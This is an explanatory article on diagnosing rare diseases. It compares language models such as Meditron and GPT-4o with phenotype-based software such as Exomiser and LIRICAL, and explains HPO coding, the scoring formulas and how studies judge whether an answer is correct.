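# Large language models in rare disease diagnosis: Meditron-70B, general models and phenotype-based software

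## Rare diseases, phenotype terms and ranked diagnoses

By the most common definition, a rare disease affects no more than 1 person in 2,000. Several thousand such diseases exist. Most doctors have never seen most of them, and patients often wait years for a correct diagnosis. For more than fifteen years, geneticists have had programs that compare a patient's signs and symptoms with a catalogue of known diseases and return the closest matches. Doctors can also describe a patient in words to a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and ask for a list of diagnoses.

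The models that researchers have tried for rare disease diagnosis include Meditron-70B, which the Swiss technical university EPFL released in late 2023. It is a medical model, made by training an existing language model further on medical text, but it was not built specifically for rare diseases. People sometimes mistakenly group it with general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2026), which compares seven language models with older software, lists it as one of three medical models.

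### What counts as rare, and how many there are

The threshold for calling a disease rare varies a little by country. An international expert panel agreed to define a rare disease as a condition with its own pattern of signs, symptoms and findings that affects at most 1 in 2,000 people in any one World Health Organization region (Wang, Whiting and colleagues, 2024, *Operational description of rare diseases*). European Union law uses the same figure. Japan is slightly stricter, at 1 in 2,500. The United States sets an absolute number, fewer than 200,000 people, or about 1 in 1,700 at today's population.

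These differences hardly matter for diagnosis, because most rare diseases fall far below all of the thresholds. Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases*, calculated that 84.5% of the diseases they analysed are ultra-rare, affecting fewer than one person in a million. Yet between 77% and 81% of people with a rare disease have one of 149 comparatively common ones. A tool could therefore do well on most patients and still fail on most diseases, and a test that samples diseases evenly will have a very different mix of cases from a clinic.

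The number of rare diseases depends on what counts as a single disease. In *The Orphanet Nomenclature and Classification of Rare Diseases for Improved Patient Recognition*, Lucano, Lagorce and colleagues (2026) report that Orphanet, an inventory coordinated by the French medical research institute Inserm, listed 6,527 in July 2025. The same release also had 1,084 subtypes and 2,173 broader groups, for a total of 9,784 entries. In *How many rare diseases are there?*, Haendel, Vasilevsky and colleagues (2020) merged several databases, counted only the most specific terms and got 10,393, a result they called preliminary. The figure usually quoted at the time was about 7,000. Lucano and colleagues object that totals of this kind mix levels of detail, so one disease can be counted several times.

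Orphanet has one entry for Fanconi anemia, an inherited fault in DNA repair that leads to bone marrow failure and cancer. Online Mendelian Inheritance in Man (OMIM), a catalogue of human genes and genetic disorders, has 22, one for each genetic subgroup (Connelly, Laraway and colleagues, 2026, *A custom phenotypic profile for Fanconi anemia*). The counts differ because Orphanet defines a disease by what a clinician can observe, while OMIM organises its entries around the link between a gene and a condition. A laboratory reading the patient's genome needs the 22 subgroups, but they are of little use to a doctor who knows only the symptoms. Mondo, a disease ontology (a structured list with parent and child terms), connects the two catalogues. It links the synonyms, codes and subtypes of the same disease, so that a program can recognise an OMIM subtype as a form of the broader Orphanet disease.

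### How long diagnosis takes

Faye, Crocione and colleagues (2024), in *Time to diagnosis and determinants of diagnostic delays*, surveyed 6,507 people in 41 European countries. On average, 4.7 years passed between the first symptom and a confirmed diagnosis. The median was only about nine months; the average is higher because a quarter of the respondents waited five years or more. People whose symptoms began between the ages of 10 and 19 waited longest, averaging 10.4 years.

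Nearly all of the delay (4.3 of the 4.7 years) came after the first contact with a doctor. About 73% of respondents reported at least one misdiagnosis, which in this survey included doctors ignoring the symptoms or attributing them to psychological causes. The respondents were volunteers, many of whom came through patient organisations and social media, so people with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer. However, *Repercussions of Diagnostic Delay in Rare Diseases*, a review, cites a similar average from hospital data, 4.8 years among 324 patients at six centres in Galicia, Spain. Both figures leave out people who never get a diagnosis. Lucano and colleagues cite an estimate from expert centres that up to half of all rare disease patients remain undiagnosed after a full investigation.

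### From a clinic note to a phenopacket

A doctor with unexplained findings draws up a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain them, with the most likely first. The order usually determines which test comes next. Diagnostic software and language models both produce such lists, and researchers judge them by how high they rank the correct disease.

In an invented example, a clinic note reads: "Boy, 14. Very tall, long thin fingers. Left lens displaced. Ultrasound shows widened aortic root. No cleft palate, no split uvula." A geneticist would think of Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder of connective tissue, and want to rule out Loeys-Dietz syndrome, which resembles it.

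Most diagnostic software cannot use the note as written, partly because doctors describe the same thing in many ways. Another doctor might have written "arachnodactyly" for the long fingers. The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a standard vocabulary of signs, symptoms and test findings, removes this variation. *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* (Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues, 2025) used the December 2024 version, which had 19,034 terms. Every term has a code and a place in a hierarchy. The displaced lens becomes "Ectopia lentis", HP:0001083, which is several levels below "Abnormality of the eye". The hierarchy lets a program give partial credit when the patient's term and the disease's term are closely related but not identical.

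| In the note | HPO term | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Very tall | Tall stature | Present |
| Long thin fingers | Arachnodactyly | Present |
| Left lens displaced | Ectopia lentis | Present |
| Widened aortic root | Aortic root aneurysm | Present |
| No cleft palate | Cleft palate | Excluded |
| No split uvula | Bifid uvula | Excluded |

Picking HPO terms out of free text by hand is slow and error-prone. *The Human Phenotype Ontology in 2024* describes software that does this and tolerates spelling mistakes, and lists negation among the known difficulties. As the last two rows of the table show, a program that detects "cleft palate" but misses the "no" will record the opposite of what the doctor found.

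Excluded findings are worth recording. A finding can be present, excluded or unrecorded. The note doesn't mention the boy's hips, so either nobody examined them or nobody wrote down the result. It does exclude a split uvula, which is some evidence against Loeys-Dietz syndrome, where a split uvula is common. Diseases also have findings that they typically lack. The HPO project's documentation gives the example of ectopia lentis (a displaced lens), which is frequent in Marfan syndrome but is not a characteristic of Loeys-Dietz syndrome 1. The boy's displaced lens is therefore evidence both for Marfan syndrome and against Loeys-Dietz syndrome.

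A phenopacket puts all of this into one standard file. As Danis, Bamshad and colleagues (2024) describe in *A corpus of GA4GH phenopackets*, the file holds the patient's identifier, sex and age at last examination. It also lists the HPO terms, each marked as present or excluded, with an age of onset if recorded. Separate fields for the diagnosis and the genetic variant that causes it stay empty until someone finds them. If a test later confirmed the boy's suspected diagnosis, his file would gain the entry OMIM:154700 (Marfan syndrome) and a variant in the gene *FBN1*.

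Danis and colleagues also built Phenopacket Store, an open collection of such files that has become a common test set. Version 0.1.19 holds 6,668 patients with 475 diseases, which the curators took from 959 publications. They accepted only papers that reported findings for each patient, so a paper stating that 7 of 12 patients had scoliosis, without saying which 7, did not qualify. The average file lists 8.2 findings that the patient has and 11.8 that were ruled out, which is probably many more exclusions than an ordinary clinic letter would contain.

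### A curated table or a trained model

Phenotype-based software, of which Exomiser and LIRICAL are the best-known examples, uses the HPO annotations, a table of which HPO terms occur in each disease and, where a source gives it, how often. One row for Marfan syndrome, reproduced in the HPO project's documentation, records protrusio acetabuli (a hip socket that bulges into the pelvis) in 113 of 146 patients and cites the source study. Rows can also record that a feature is absent. HPO's *Frequency annotations* gives the example of selective IgM deficiency, a shortage of one class of antibody, with a note that low levels of another class, IgA, are not a feature of the disease.

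In December 2024 the annotations covered 8,333 diseases. This number appears to refer to OMIM entries, since *Revisiting Minamata disease through computational phenotypic similarity analysis* counts 8,319 OMIM diseases in the August 2024 file. It also counts 4,256 Orphanet diseases, but the two sets overlap heavily, so adding them to get a total above 12,000 would count many diseases twice. The number of terms per disease varies widely. For the OMIM diseases in the March 2025 version, Groza, Marcello and colleagues (2025) report a median of 13 and a maximum of 211 in *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases*.

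Some of these rows come from curators who read the medical literature, and others, as the HPO project explains, come from automatic text mining of OMIM's clinical summaries. The annotations are careful work, but they are far from complete for every disease. For Fanconi anemia, Connelly and colleagues found 215 terms in the OMIM annotations and 106 in the Orphanet annotations, with only 36 in both.

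The software compares the patient's HPO terms with those of each disease in the table, scores each disease and sorts the list by score. Programs use different formulas, but none can return a disease that is missing from the table. A user can trace any match back to a row in the table and usually to a publication.

A language model stores what it learned about Marfan syndrome across billions of numerical weights, not in a table like this. Training adjusts those weights until the model predicts the next word well across a very large body of text. When asked about the boy, the model writes disease names that fit the patterns in that text. It can name a disease that no curator has annotated, but it can also write a plausible name that is wrong, with no table row to check it against.

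A fair comparison of language models and Exomiser requires giving both the same information. Reese and colleagues wrote a program that turns a phenopacket into a written prompt listing the patient's sex and ages, the findings present and the findings excluded, in that order. It leaves out the diagnosis and the genetic data. Chimirri and colleagues used the same program, with an instruction that the patient has a genetic disease and a request for an ordered list of candidates. Exomiser reads the phenopacket directly. It returns a ranked list of OMIM or Orphanet codes, while the language model returns ordinary disease names, which researchers must match to codes (grounding) before scoring them.

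The Monarch Initiative, a research consortium, develops HPO, Mondo and Exomiser, and several of its leading members also co-authored Phenopacket Store and the benchmarks by Reese and by Chimirri. This overlap is one reason the resources work together so well, but it also makes the results of comparisons by groups outside the consortium worth close attention.

### Counting correct answers

The usual score is top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first k answers. Some papers call it Recall@k. Most report it for k = 1, 3 and 10. Suppose a tool produces a list for each of five patients:

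| Patient | Position of the correct disease | In top 1? | In top 3? | In top 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| C | 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| D | 8 | No | No | Yes |
| E | Not on the list | No | No | No |
| Score | | 1/5 = 20% | 3/5 = 60% | 4/5 = 80% |

Every case that counts as correct for top-1 also counts for top-3 and top-10, so the score cannot fall as k grows. Top-1 accuracy is closest to what people mean by "the tool got it right". Top-10 accuracy suits a doctor who is willing to read the whole list and rule out what does not fit. Neither measures how bad a miss was. For patient E, a list full of closely related disorders scores zero, as does a list of unrelated ones.

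A model's top-10 score also depends partly on how many diseases it lists. Exomiser can rank every disease in its table, but the two language models that Chimirri and colleagues tested, GPT-4o and Meditron3-70B (a successor to Meditron-70B), wrote about 544,000 disease names across 98,340 lists, an average of about 5.5 per list. A list of six names cannot include the correct diagnosis at positions seven to ten.

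When Chimirri and colleagues prompted GPT-4o (the August 2024 version) in Japanese, 247 of the 4,917 cases produced no usable list of diagnoses. They excluded those cases and reported a top-1 accuracy of 16.9%. A doctor waiting for a suggestion would probably count them as failures, which lowers the figure to 16.1%. In English, only one case had this problem, so excluding it makes no visible difference.

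## How phenotype-based software ranks diseases

Phenotype-based software compares a patient's HPO terms with a disease's and scores the match as a single number. Most programs calculate this score using semantic similarity, likelihood ratios or some variation on them. These methods address two problems with simply counting the terms that appear on both lists. A simple count would give a match on short stature, which occurs in many diseases, as much weight as a match on a displaced lens. It would also ignore a term that differed slightly from the one in the disease's annotations.

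### Semantic similarity

The calculation starts with how specific each term is. The usual measure is information content, which Groza and colleagues define from the HPO annotations:

IC(t) = −ln(diseases annotated with t / all diseases)

A disease counts towards a term if its annotations contain that term or any term below it in the hierarchy, because a person with a polar cataract also has a cataract. In a catalogue of 8,000 diseases, a term found in 8 of them has an information content of −ln(8/8,000), or 6.91, while a term found in 2,000 has 1.39. The term at the top of the hierarchy covers every disease, so it scores zero. In the lecture *Bioontologies*, Peter Robinson traces the method to Resnik's 1995 work on comparing concepts of any kind, such as "pebble" and "stone". Some programs apply the same principle but count genes instead of diseases, as *Clinical phenotype-based gene prioritization*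 does.

To compare two terms, the program looks for their most informative common ancestor, which is the most specific term that covers both. The information content of that ancestor is the similarity score. Suppose a patient has a zonular cataract, a clouding of one layer of the lens. With invented counts, the scores against four possible disease annotations would be:

| Term in the disease's annotations | Most informative common ancestor | Diseases with that ancestor | Score |
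|---|---|---|---|
| Zonular cataract | Zonular cataract | 8 | 6.91 |
| Polar cataract | Cataract | 400 | 3.00 |
| Retinal degeneration | A broad eye term | 2,000 | 1.39 |
| Hip dislocation | The top term | 8,000 | 0 |

The polar cataract is a close match and scores a little under half as much as an exact match. Another eye problem scores only a little, because a quarter of the diseases in this catalogue affect the eye.

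A patient has several findings, so the program takes the best match for each one and averages the results. For a patient P with m terms and a disease D:

sim(P→D) = (1/m) × the sum, over each patient term p, of the highest IC(MICA(p, d)) for any disease term d

MICA stands for most informative common ancestor. The program then repeats the calculation in reverse, finding the patient's best-matching term for each of the disease's terms. The average of the two results is the symmetric best-match average.

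Say the patient has a zonular cataract and hearing impairment, and the disease's annotations list polar cataract, hearing impairment and seizures. The cataract match scores 3.00. If 1,000 of the 8,000 diseases involve hearing impairment, that exact match scores 2.08. The average over the patient's two features is (3.00 + 2.08)/2, or 2.54. The average over the disease's three features is (3.00 + 2.08 + 0)/3, or 1.69, because the seizures have no counterpart in the patient. The final score is the mean of the two averages, 2.11.

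The second direction, from disease to patient, matters because annotation lists vary widely in length. A disease with 200 terms will have one close to almost any finding, and a calculation from the patient's side alone would not penalise it for the 190 terms that match nothing in the patient. But the second direction also lowers young patients' scores for features they have not yet developed.

In the form Robinson presents, the 2009 program Phenomizer averages match scores over the patient's features but not the disease's. According to the scoping review *Diagnosis support systems for rare diseases*, it then accounts for chance matches by ranking diseases by P value, the probability of a score at least that high arising by chance.

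Nearly all rare disease ranking methods use the symmetric score or include it as a baseline, according to Groza and colleagues. In its basic form, the score does not account for how often a feature occurs in the disease or which findings the doctor has ruled out, both of which a geneticist would use. It also has no absolute meaning, so a score of 2.11 may put a disease at the top of the list without indicating whether the patient probably has it.

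### Likelihood ratios

LIRICAL attaches a probability to each disease. Robinson, Ravanmehr and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Clinical Genomics with a Likelihood Ratio Paradigm*, treat every recorded finding as if it were a diagnostic test and calculate its likelihood ratio:

LR = probability of the finding in people with the disease / probability of the finding in people without it

The disease becomes more likely if the ratio is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. The numerator comes from the frequencies in the HPO annotations. For example, 19 of 437 people with neurofibromatosis type 1 had seizures, which gives about 4%. Where the annotations give no frequency, the program uses 100%, which favours diseases that curators have described in less detail.

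The denominator is harder to estimate because nobody knows how common each of some 13,000 abnormalities is in the general population. Robinson and colleagues instead assume that anyone being tested has some genetic disease, so the denominator becomes the finding's average frequency across all the diseases in the catalogue. If a finding occurs in every patient with the disease in question and in every patient with 13 of the 7,622 others, the ratio is 7,622/13, or about 586.

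This is close to information content. If a feature occurs in every patient with the diseases annotated with it, the ratio is the total number of diseases divided by the number with that annotation, and its natural logarithm is the information content. A finding in 8 of 8,000 diseases has a ratio of 1,000, and ln(1,000) is 6.91. The methods differ when frequencies vary. If seizures occurred on average in 15% of patients across all genetic diseases, the ratio for neurofibromatosis type 1 would be about 0.3. A seizure would then count against the diagnosis, whereas semantic similarity would count it in favor because seizures are among the disease's annotations.

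The program multiplies the ratios together and then multiplies the result by the pre-test odds, the odds of the disease before anyone has looked at the findings. LIRICAL gives every disease the same starting probability. With about 8,000 diseases, the pre-test odds are near 1 to 8,000. Take a patient with three findings whose ratios for one disease are 50, 200 and 20:

- Combined ratio: 50 × 200 × 20 = 200,000
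- Posterior odds: 200,000 / 8,000 = 25 to 1
- Posterior probability: 25/26, or about 96%

Three fairly specific findings are enough to raise a disease's probability from 1 in 8,000 to near certainty. A fourth finding unrelated to the disease would have a ratio of 1/100, which would cut the odds to 1 to 4 and the probability to 20%. The disease could still rank first, because an unrelated finding usually lowers the odds of most competing diseases as well.

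LIRICAL also uses the HPO hierarchy, but with more rules than a similarity score needs. LIRICAL's documentation and the 2020 paper set them out as follows:

| How the patient's term relates to the disease's | What the program uses |
|---|---|
| Identical | The feature's frequency in the disease |
| More general ("Cataract" for "Polar cataract") | The highest frequency among the disease's matching specific terms |
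| One step more specific ("Orthostatic syncope" for "Syncope") | The frequency of the disease's term, divided by its number of child terms |
| More distantly related | The ratio for the closest shared ancestor, but at least 1/100 |
| Unrelated | A ratio of 1/100 |

In the third row, if 72% of patients with a disease have syncope (fainting) and HPO lists three kinds of it, each kind gets 24%. A distant relation can count against a disease. In the documentation's example, a patient's macular degeneration is linked to the disease only through "Abnormal retinal morphology", and the ratio is 0.127.

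### Findings that are absent

The same calculation can include findings the doctor has ruled out. LIRICAL's strongest rules apply when a disease is explicitly annotated as lacking a feature. If the patient has that feature, the program divides the disease's odds by 1,000. If the doctor has ruled it out, the program multiplies the odds by 1,000. Robinson and colleagues call the first value arbitrary. For the 14-year-old boy with the displaced lens (ectopia lentis), the first rule would lower the odds of the form of Loeys-Dietz syndrome whose annotations exclude that feature.

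When the annotations don't mention the excluded finding, the ratio is close to 1 (1.008 in one example from the documentation) and has almost no effect on the ranking. Most exclusions probably fall into this group, because the September 2019 annotations had only 921 explicit exclusions across 7,623 diseases.

The documentation is less clear about a patient who lacks a feature that the disease usually has. It shows a ratio of 0.001 under the label "Excluded in query and present in disease", but the text above the example describes the opposite, a feature that the patient has and the disease lacks. The ratio as ordinarily defined should depend on how common the feature is among people with and without the disease. If 90% of people with the disease and 10% of other patients have a feature, its absence has a ratio of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11.

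Explicitly excluding a finding can determine which disease ranks first. Robinson and colleagues found ten published cases in which an excluded finding separated the correct disease from a similar one. With the exclusion entered, LIRICAL ranked the correct disease first in all ten cases, with an average probability of 98.9%. Without it, the correct disease had an average rank of 1.3 and an average probability of 72.6%.

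### How far to trust the probabilities

Multiplying the ratios is only correct if the findings are independent, and findings in one patient are often related. Suppose that, in the example with ratios of 50, 200 and 20, everyone who has the second finding also has the third, whatever their disease. The third then adds no information, so the correct combined ratio is 10,000, the odds are 1.25 to 1 and the probability is 56% instead of 96%. The boy's tall stature and long fingers are probably also linked. Treating related findings as independent affects the ranking less than the probability, because it inflates the probabilities of several similar diseases at once.

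The equal starting odds are also a simplification, as some rare diseases are thousands of times more common than others. Robinson and colleagues defend equal odds for patients who reach genome sequencing, arguing that doctors have probably already recognised the more common genetic diseases. For general care, they suggest using Orphanet's prevalence figures. Beckwith, Danis and colleagues (2024) report in *Leveraging clinical intuition to improve accuracy of phenotype-driven prioritization* that most other programs also treat all diseases as equally likely, usually implicitly.

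Beckwith and colleagues built an extension, ClintLR, that lets a doctor raise the starting probability for a group of diseases. At a setting of 5, the starting probability of each disease in a small group rises from about 1.2 in 10,000 to 7.2 in 10,000, which would turn posterior odds of 25 to 1 into roughly 150 to 1. In 787 published cases, the correct disease moved up the list on average. However, the researchers always raised a group that contained the correct disease, and they warn that raising the wrong group can move the correct disease down.

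LIRICAL's probabilities for different diseases need not add up to 100%, because it calculates each disease's probability separately, against all the others. Two similar diseases can therefore both look almost certain. In one simulated patient with Marfan syndrome and a variant in *FBN1*, LIRICAL gave Marfan syndrome 100% and Marfan lipodystrophy syndrome, which involves the same gene, 99%. The percentages are best read as a measure of how well each disease fits the patient.

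For each result, LIRICAL draws a bar for every finding, and the bar's direction shows whether the finding supports the disease or counts against it. A doctor can see which findings matter, remove a doubtful one and run the program again. Robinson and colleagues ran LIRICAL and Phenomizer on 384 published cases without genetic data. LIRICAL placed the correct disease in the top three in 43.7% of cases, compared with 35.3% for Phenomizer.

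### Exomiser with and without genetic data

Exomiser was designed to find the gene responsible for a patient's disease, and its scoring still works gene by gene. The phenotype part is a form of semantic similarity that produces a score from 0 to 1. Genomics England, which uses Exomiser in the British health service's rare disease testing, explains that the score depends on how far apart two terms are in the hierarchy and how common their shared feature is. For each gene, Exomiser compares the patient's HPO terms with:

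- human diseases in OMIM and Orphanet that involve the gene
- mice and zebrafish with a fault in the equivalent gene
- diseases and animals linked to neighbouring genes, meaning genes whose proteins interact with this gene's protein, at a reduced weight

The gene's phenotype score is the highest of these scores. For *FBN1*, that would be the score for Marfan syndrome, because the boy's findings would match it far better than Weill-Marchesani syndrome 2, another *FBN1* disease, in which patients are short.

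In 2014, *Improved exome prioritization of disease genes through cross-species phenotype comparison* introduced the first version of the method, which already included a library of 28,176 mouse models. The animal data are meant for finding new disease genes, since a gene with no known human disease can still score well if mice with a fault in that gene resemble the patient. For routine diagnosis, Exomiser's *Analysis/Job File Configuration* recommends comparing with human diseases only.

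In phenotype-only mode, Exomiser uses only the HPO terms, without the analysis of genetic variants that it was also built to do. Reese and colleagues used this mode to compare Exomiser with language models, running version 14.0.1 with disease data from June 2024.

The other half begins with a file of the patient's genetic variants. With the standard settings, Exomiser first discards variants that are poor quality or too common to cause a rare disease, along with most variants outside the coding parts of genes. For a dominant disease, where one faulty copy of the gene is enough, the limit is a frequency of 0.1% in any reference population. Exomiser then checks whether the remaining variants fit a pattern of inheritance. If the pattern doesn't match the one known for the disease, it halves the gene's phenotype score, as *An Improved Phenotype-Driven Tool for Rare Mendelian Variant Prioritization*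 describes.

Each remaining variant gets its own score from 0 to 1 for how rare it is and how likely it is to damage the protein. *Computational evaluation of exome sequence data using human and model organism phenotypes* gives the version used in 2015, which multiplied a damage score by a frequency score:

Frequency score = max(0, 1 − 0.13533 × e^(100f))

Here f is the variant's highest frequency in the reference populations, as a fraction. A variant with a frequency of 1% scores 0.63, and one at 2% scores zero. A logistic regression, a standard statistical formula for weighing several inputs, then combines the variant and phenotype scores into one score for the gene. A gene needs high scores on both to reach the top. If the boy's file contained a rare, damaging *FBN1* variant, *FBN1* would move ahead of genes that have no suspicious variant but whose diseases fit his symptoms equally well.

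LIRICAL can also use the patient's genetic variants. It treats the variants in each disease's gene as one more test with its own likelihood ratio, based on how often healthy people carry apparently damaging variants in that gene. If such variants are extremely rare in healthy people, a damaging variant can have a ratio above 30,000, more than most symptoms can contribute. Unlike earlier gene-based programs, LIRICAL can also rank diseases with no known gene, which made up 2,431 of the 7,623 diseases in the HPO data in 2019.

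### PhenoBrain and PubCaseFinder

Later studies also compare language models with PhenoBrain and PubCaseFinder. For example, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use both alongside Exomiser and LIRICAL in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*.

PhenoBrain, developed by researchers in Beijing, has one component that extracts HPO terms from Chinese hospital records and another that ranks diseases by combining the results of several methods. Combining methods helps when they make different mistakes. PubCaseFinder, a Japanese web service, compares a patient's HPO terms with disease profiles. Its developers supplemented the curated profiles with links between diseases and symptoms mined from published case reports, so it can use features that curators have not yet added. Neither program needs genetic data to rank diseases.

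### Consistent answers, but only from good input

All of these programs score every annotated disease in the catalogue, so no doctor or program has to list candidates first. A disease known in only three families gets the same calculation as Marfan syndrome. The same terms, software version and data give the same list every time. A laboratory can therefore repeat an analysis years later, or rerun it with updated annotations and know that the update caused any change.

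The programs depend heavily on the person or software that codes the findings. According to Exomiser's documentation, it is "critical" that the terms are as detailed as possible, but doctors often can't provide that detail. In an example from Robinson and colleagues, a general practitioner can record reduced visual acuity, but it may take an ophthalmologist to see that the cause is a Y-shaped cataract. To simulate poor coding, they replaced every term in each of their 384 cases with one two levels more general and added two random findings to each case. The average probability that LIRICAL assigned to the correct disease fell from 67% to 50%, even though the program also had the causal variant in each case.

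Real hospital records are even harder for phenotype-based software. In *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used software to extract HPO terms from the records of 4,306 patients with confirmed rare diseases. Given those terms, Exomiser ranked the correct disease first in only 5.7% of cases. In 55% of the records, at most one extracted finding exactly matched the annotations for the patient's disease. The other findings were unrelated, too vague or missing from the annotations.

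Yang and colleagues then removed every term that did not match the confirmed disease. Exomiser's top-5 accuracy rose from 13% to 37% among patients with two to four matching findings, and from 13% to 43% among those with more than four. The correct disease was still missing from the top five in more than half of the cases. These figures are not achievable in a clinic, because this filtering requires knowing the diagnosis already, but they indicate how much of the problem came from irrelevant terms.

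Some information in a patient's record has no HPO term, such as how the patient responded to a drug, what a relative died of or the order in which symptoms appeared. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of losing this information by giving their language model, RaDaR, either the full record or only the phenotype terms extracted from it. With only the terms, RaDaR's top-5 accuracy fell from 66.9% to 35.1% at Peking Union Medical College Hospital, and by a similar amount or more at two other hospitals. Part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar format, because RaDaR was trained mainly on ordinary clinical text. Errors in extracting the terms probably also contributed.

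Good coding can't help with a disease that has no annotations. In the data that Groza and colleagues used, 306 of 8,669 OMIM diseases and 6,611 of 10,892 Orphanet entries had none, although some of those Orphanet entries have an annotated equivalent in OMIM. Thin or outdated annotations cause a milder version of the same problem, which curators can fix. *Curation and expansion of the Human Phenotype Ontology for systemic autoinflammatory diseases* reports that LIRICAL matched patients to their diseases more accurately after specialists revised the HPO terms and annotations for these diseases, which cause repeated fevers and inflammation.

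## Deciding whether a written answer is correct

Exomiser lists diseases by code, so a program can score its list by comparing those codes with the code of the patient's confirmed diagnosis. A language model may instead write a synonym of the confirmed diagnosis, a broader disease, a different subtype or a closely related disease, and researchers need a rule for which of these to count as correct. Reese and colleagues reviewed 36 earlier studies of language models and found that reported accuracy varied widely, even among studies that used the same input data. They suspected that subjective decisions about what counted as a match caused some of the variation.

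In 34 of the 36 studies, people, usually physicians, decided whether an answer was correct. The alternatives are to ask a second language model, compare genes instead of diseases, or map each disease name to a code in a disease ontology and compare the codes.

### One answer list under four rules

Geleophysic dysplasia is an inherited disorder that causes short stature, short hands and feet, stiff joints and thickened skin. It has three genetic subtypes, and subtype 2 results from a fault in *FBN1*, the gene also involved in Marfan syndrome. Suppose a patient has subtype 2, and a model given only the symptoms returns the five diseases in the invented list below. The last column shows the gene the model would name for each disease if asked for genes.

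| Position | Disease named | Gene named |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weill-Marchesani syndrome | *FBN1* |
| 2 | Acromicric dysplasia | *FBN1* |
| 3 | Geleophysic dysplasia | *ADAMTSL2* |
| 4 | Hurler syndrome | *IDUA* |
| 5 | Achondroplasia | *FGFR3* |

The position of the correct answer depends on the rule:

| Rule | Position of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Human judge who accepts the clinical name | 3 |
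| Human judge who requires the subtype | Not on the list |
| Language model as judge | 3 or not on the list, depending on its instructions |
| Gene symbols | 1 |
| Grounding, with credit for a broader term | 3 |
| Grounding, without that credit | Not on the list |

When answers are scored by gene symbol, the model gets full credit for an answer based on Weill-Marchesani syndrome, which the patient does not have. It gets no credit for geleophysic dysplasia, because *ADAMTSL2* is the gene for subtype 1.

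### Human judges

A doctor can recognise a correct answer in unfamiliar wording and can tell a useful near miss from a useless one. Kanjee, Crowe and Rodman (2023), in *Accuracy of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model in a Complex Diagnostic Challenge*, gave GPT-4 difficult teaching cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and scored each list on a scale that has no score of 1. They published an example of each score:

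| Score | Meaning | Published diagnosis | GPT-4's first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Correct diagnosis on the list | Encephalitis due to Behçet disease | Neuro-Behçet disease |
| 4 | Something very close | *Listeria* infection of the heart muscle | Lyme carditis |
| 3 | Something related that might help | *Erysipelothrix* infection | Streptococcal skin infection |
| 2 | Something related but unlikely to help | Inflammation related to cerebral amyloid angiopathy | Autoimmune encephalitis |
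| 0 | Nothing close | Anti-MDA5 dermatomyositis | Valley fever, a fungal infection |

Two of the researchers scored every list independently, and the third settled disagreements. They started with 80 cases and excluded 10. In the remaining 70, the two scorers gave the same score 46 times, or 66%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.57:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

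A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. The two figures together imply that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 20% of cases.

Reese and colleagues cite the 66% figure as a reason to avoid manual scoring. The figure probably exaggerates the problem for top-k accuracy, which only requires scorers to judge a list right or wrong, because two scorers who gave a list 2 and 3 would both call it wrong. But a disagreement between 4 and 5 changes the result, and many answers about rare diseases are near misses of this kind.

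Reese and colleagues describe two near misses from their earlier tests of GPT-4 on cases from the same journal. One patient had a heart attack associated with pregnancy, probably from a tear in a coronary artery. GPT-4's answers included peripartum cardiomyopathy and heart failure from severe pre-eclampsia, which are also heart complications of pregnancy but are incorrect here. The other patient had *Staphylococcus aureus* in the blood and in a vascular graft. GPT-4's fourth answer was an infection of the aortic valve, which is similar but has the wrong location and doesn't name the bacterium. A generous judge might accept it because the patient would probably receive antibiotics either way.

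Studies also differ in how closely an answer must match the diagnosis. In *Performance of ChatGPT-4o and Four Open-Source Large Language Models in Generating Diagnoses*, which used diseases from China's official rare disease catalogue, the two reviewing physicians accepted exact names, synonyms and broader categories. Under that rule "geleophysic dysplasia" would be correct, and "skeletal dysplasia" might be too. Written criteria can help people score consistently. *Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients* cites a study by Khan and O'Sullivan in which ten physicians using a grading rubric agreed strongly, but they scored only ten cases.

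Time also limits how many answers a doctor can check. The studies that Reese and colleagues reviewed had a median of 78 cases, but Chimirri and colleagues collected 98,340 lists. A doctor who spent one minute on each list would need about 1,640 hours.

### A language model as judge

A second language model can cheaply read thousands of lists of predicted diseases and recognise most synonyms. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to score DeepRare and the tools they compared it with in *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning*. DeepRare combines a language model with search and diagnostic software. GPT-4o received five predicted diseases and the confirmed diagnosis, and had to reply with the position of the match, or "No" if there was none.

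To check GPT-4o's verdicts, eight rare disease specialists scored 240 cases themselves. Their scores matched GPT-4o's in 88% of cases. In another 10%, the specialists judged the correct diagnosis to be higher on the list than GPT-4o did. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the specialists accepted diagnoses in the same broad category, whereas GPT-4o required a precise match. If so, the automatic scores are slightly low by the specialists' standard.

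GPT-4o's strictness matters little for a comparison if it is equally strict with every tool, but an overall agreement rate can't show whether it is. GPT-4o was also one of the models under test, so it scored its own answers. Without separate agreement rates for each tool, readers can't tell whether a difference of a few percentage points between two tools comes from the tools or from the judge.

The instructions to GPT-4o, which Zhao and colleagues published in full, do not define a match. In one of their examples, the confirmed diagnosis was distal renal tubular acidosis 4 with haemolytic anaemia, a kidney disorder combined with a blood disorder. DeepRare ranked distal renal tubular acidosis 1 first and the correct subtype second. GPT-4o could score this list as either a top-1 success or a failure, because the instructions do not specify whether the wrong subtype of the right disease counts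 as correct.

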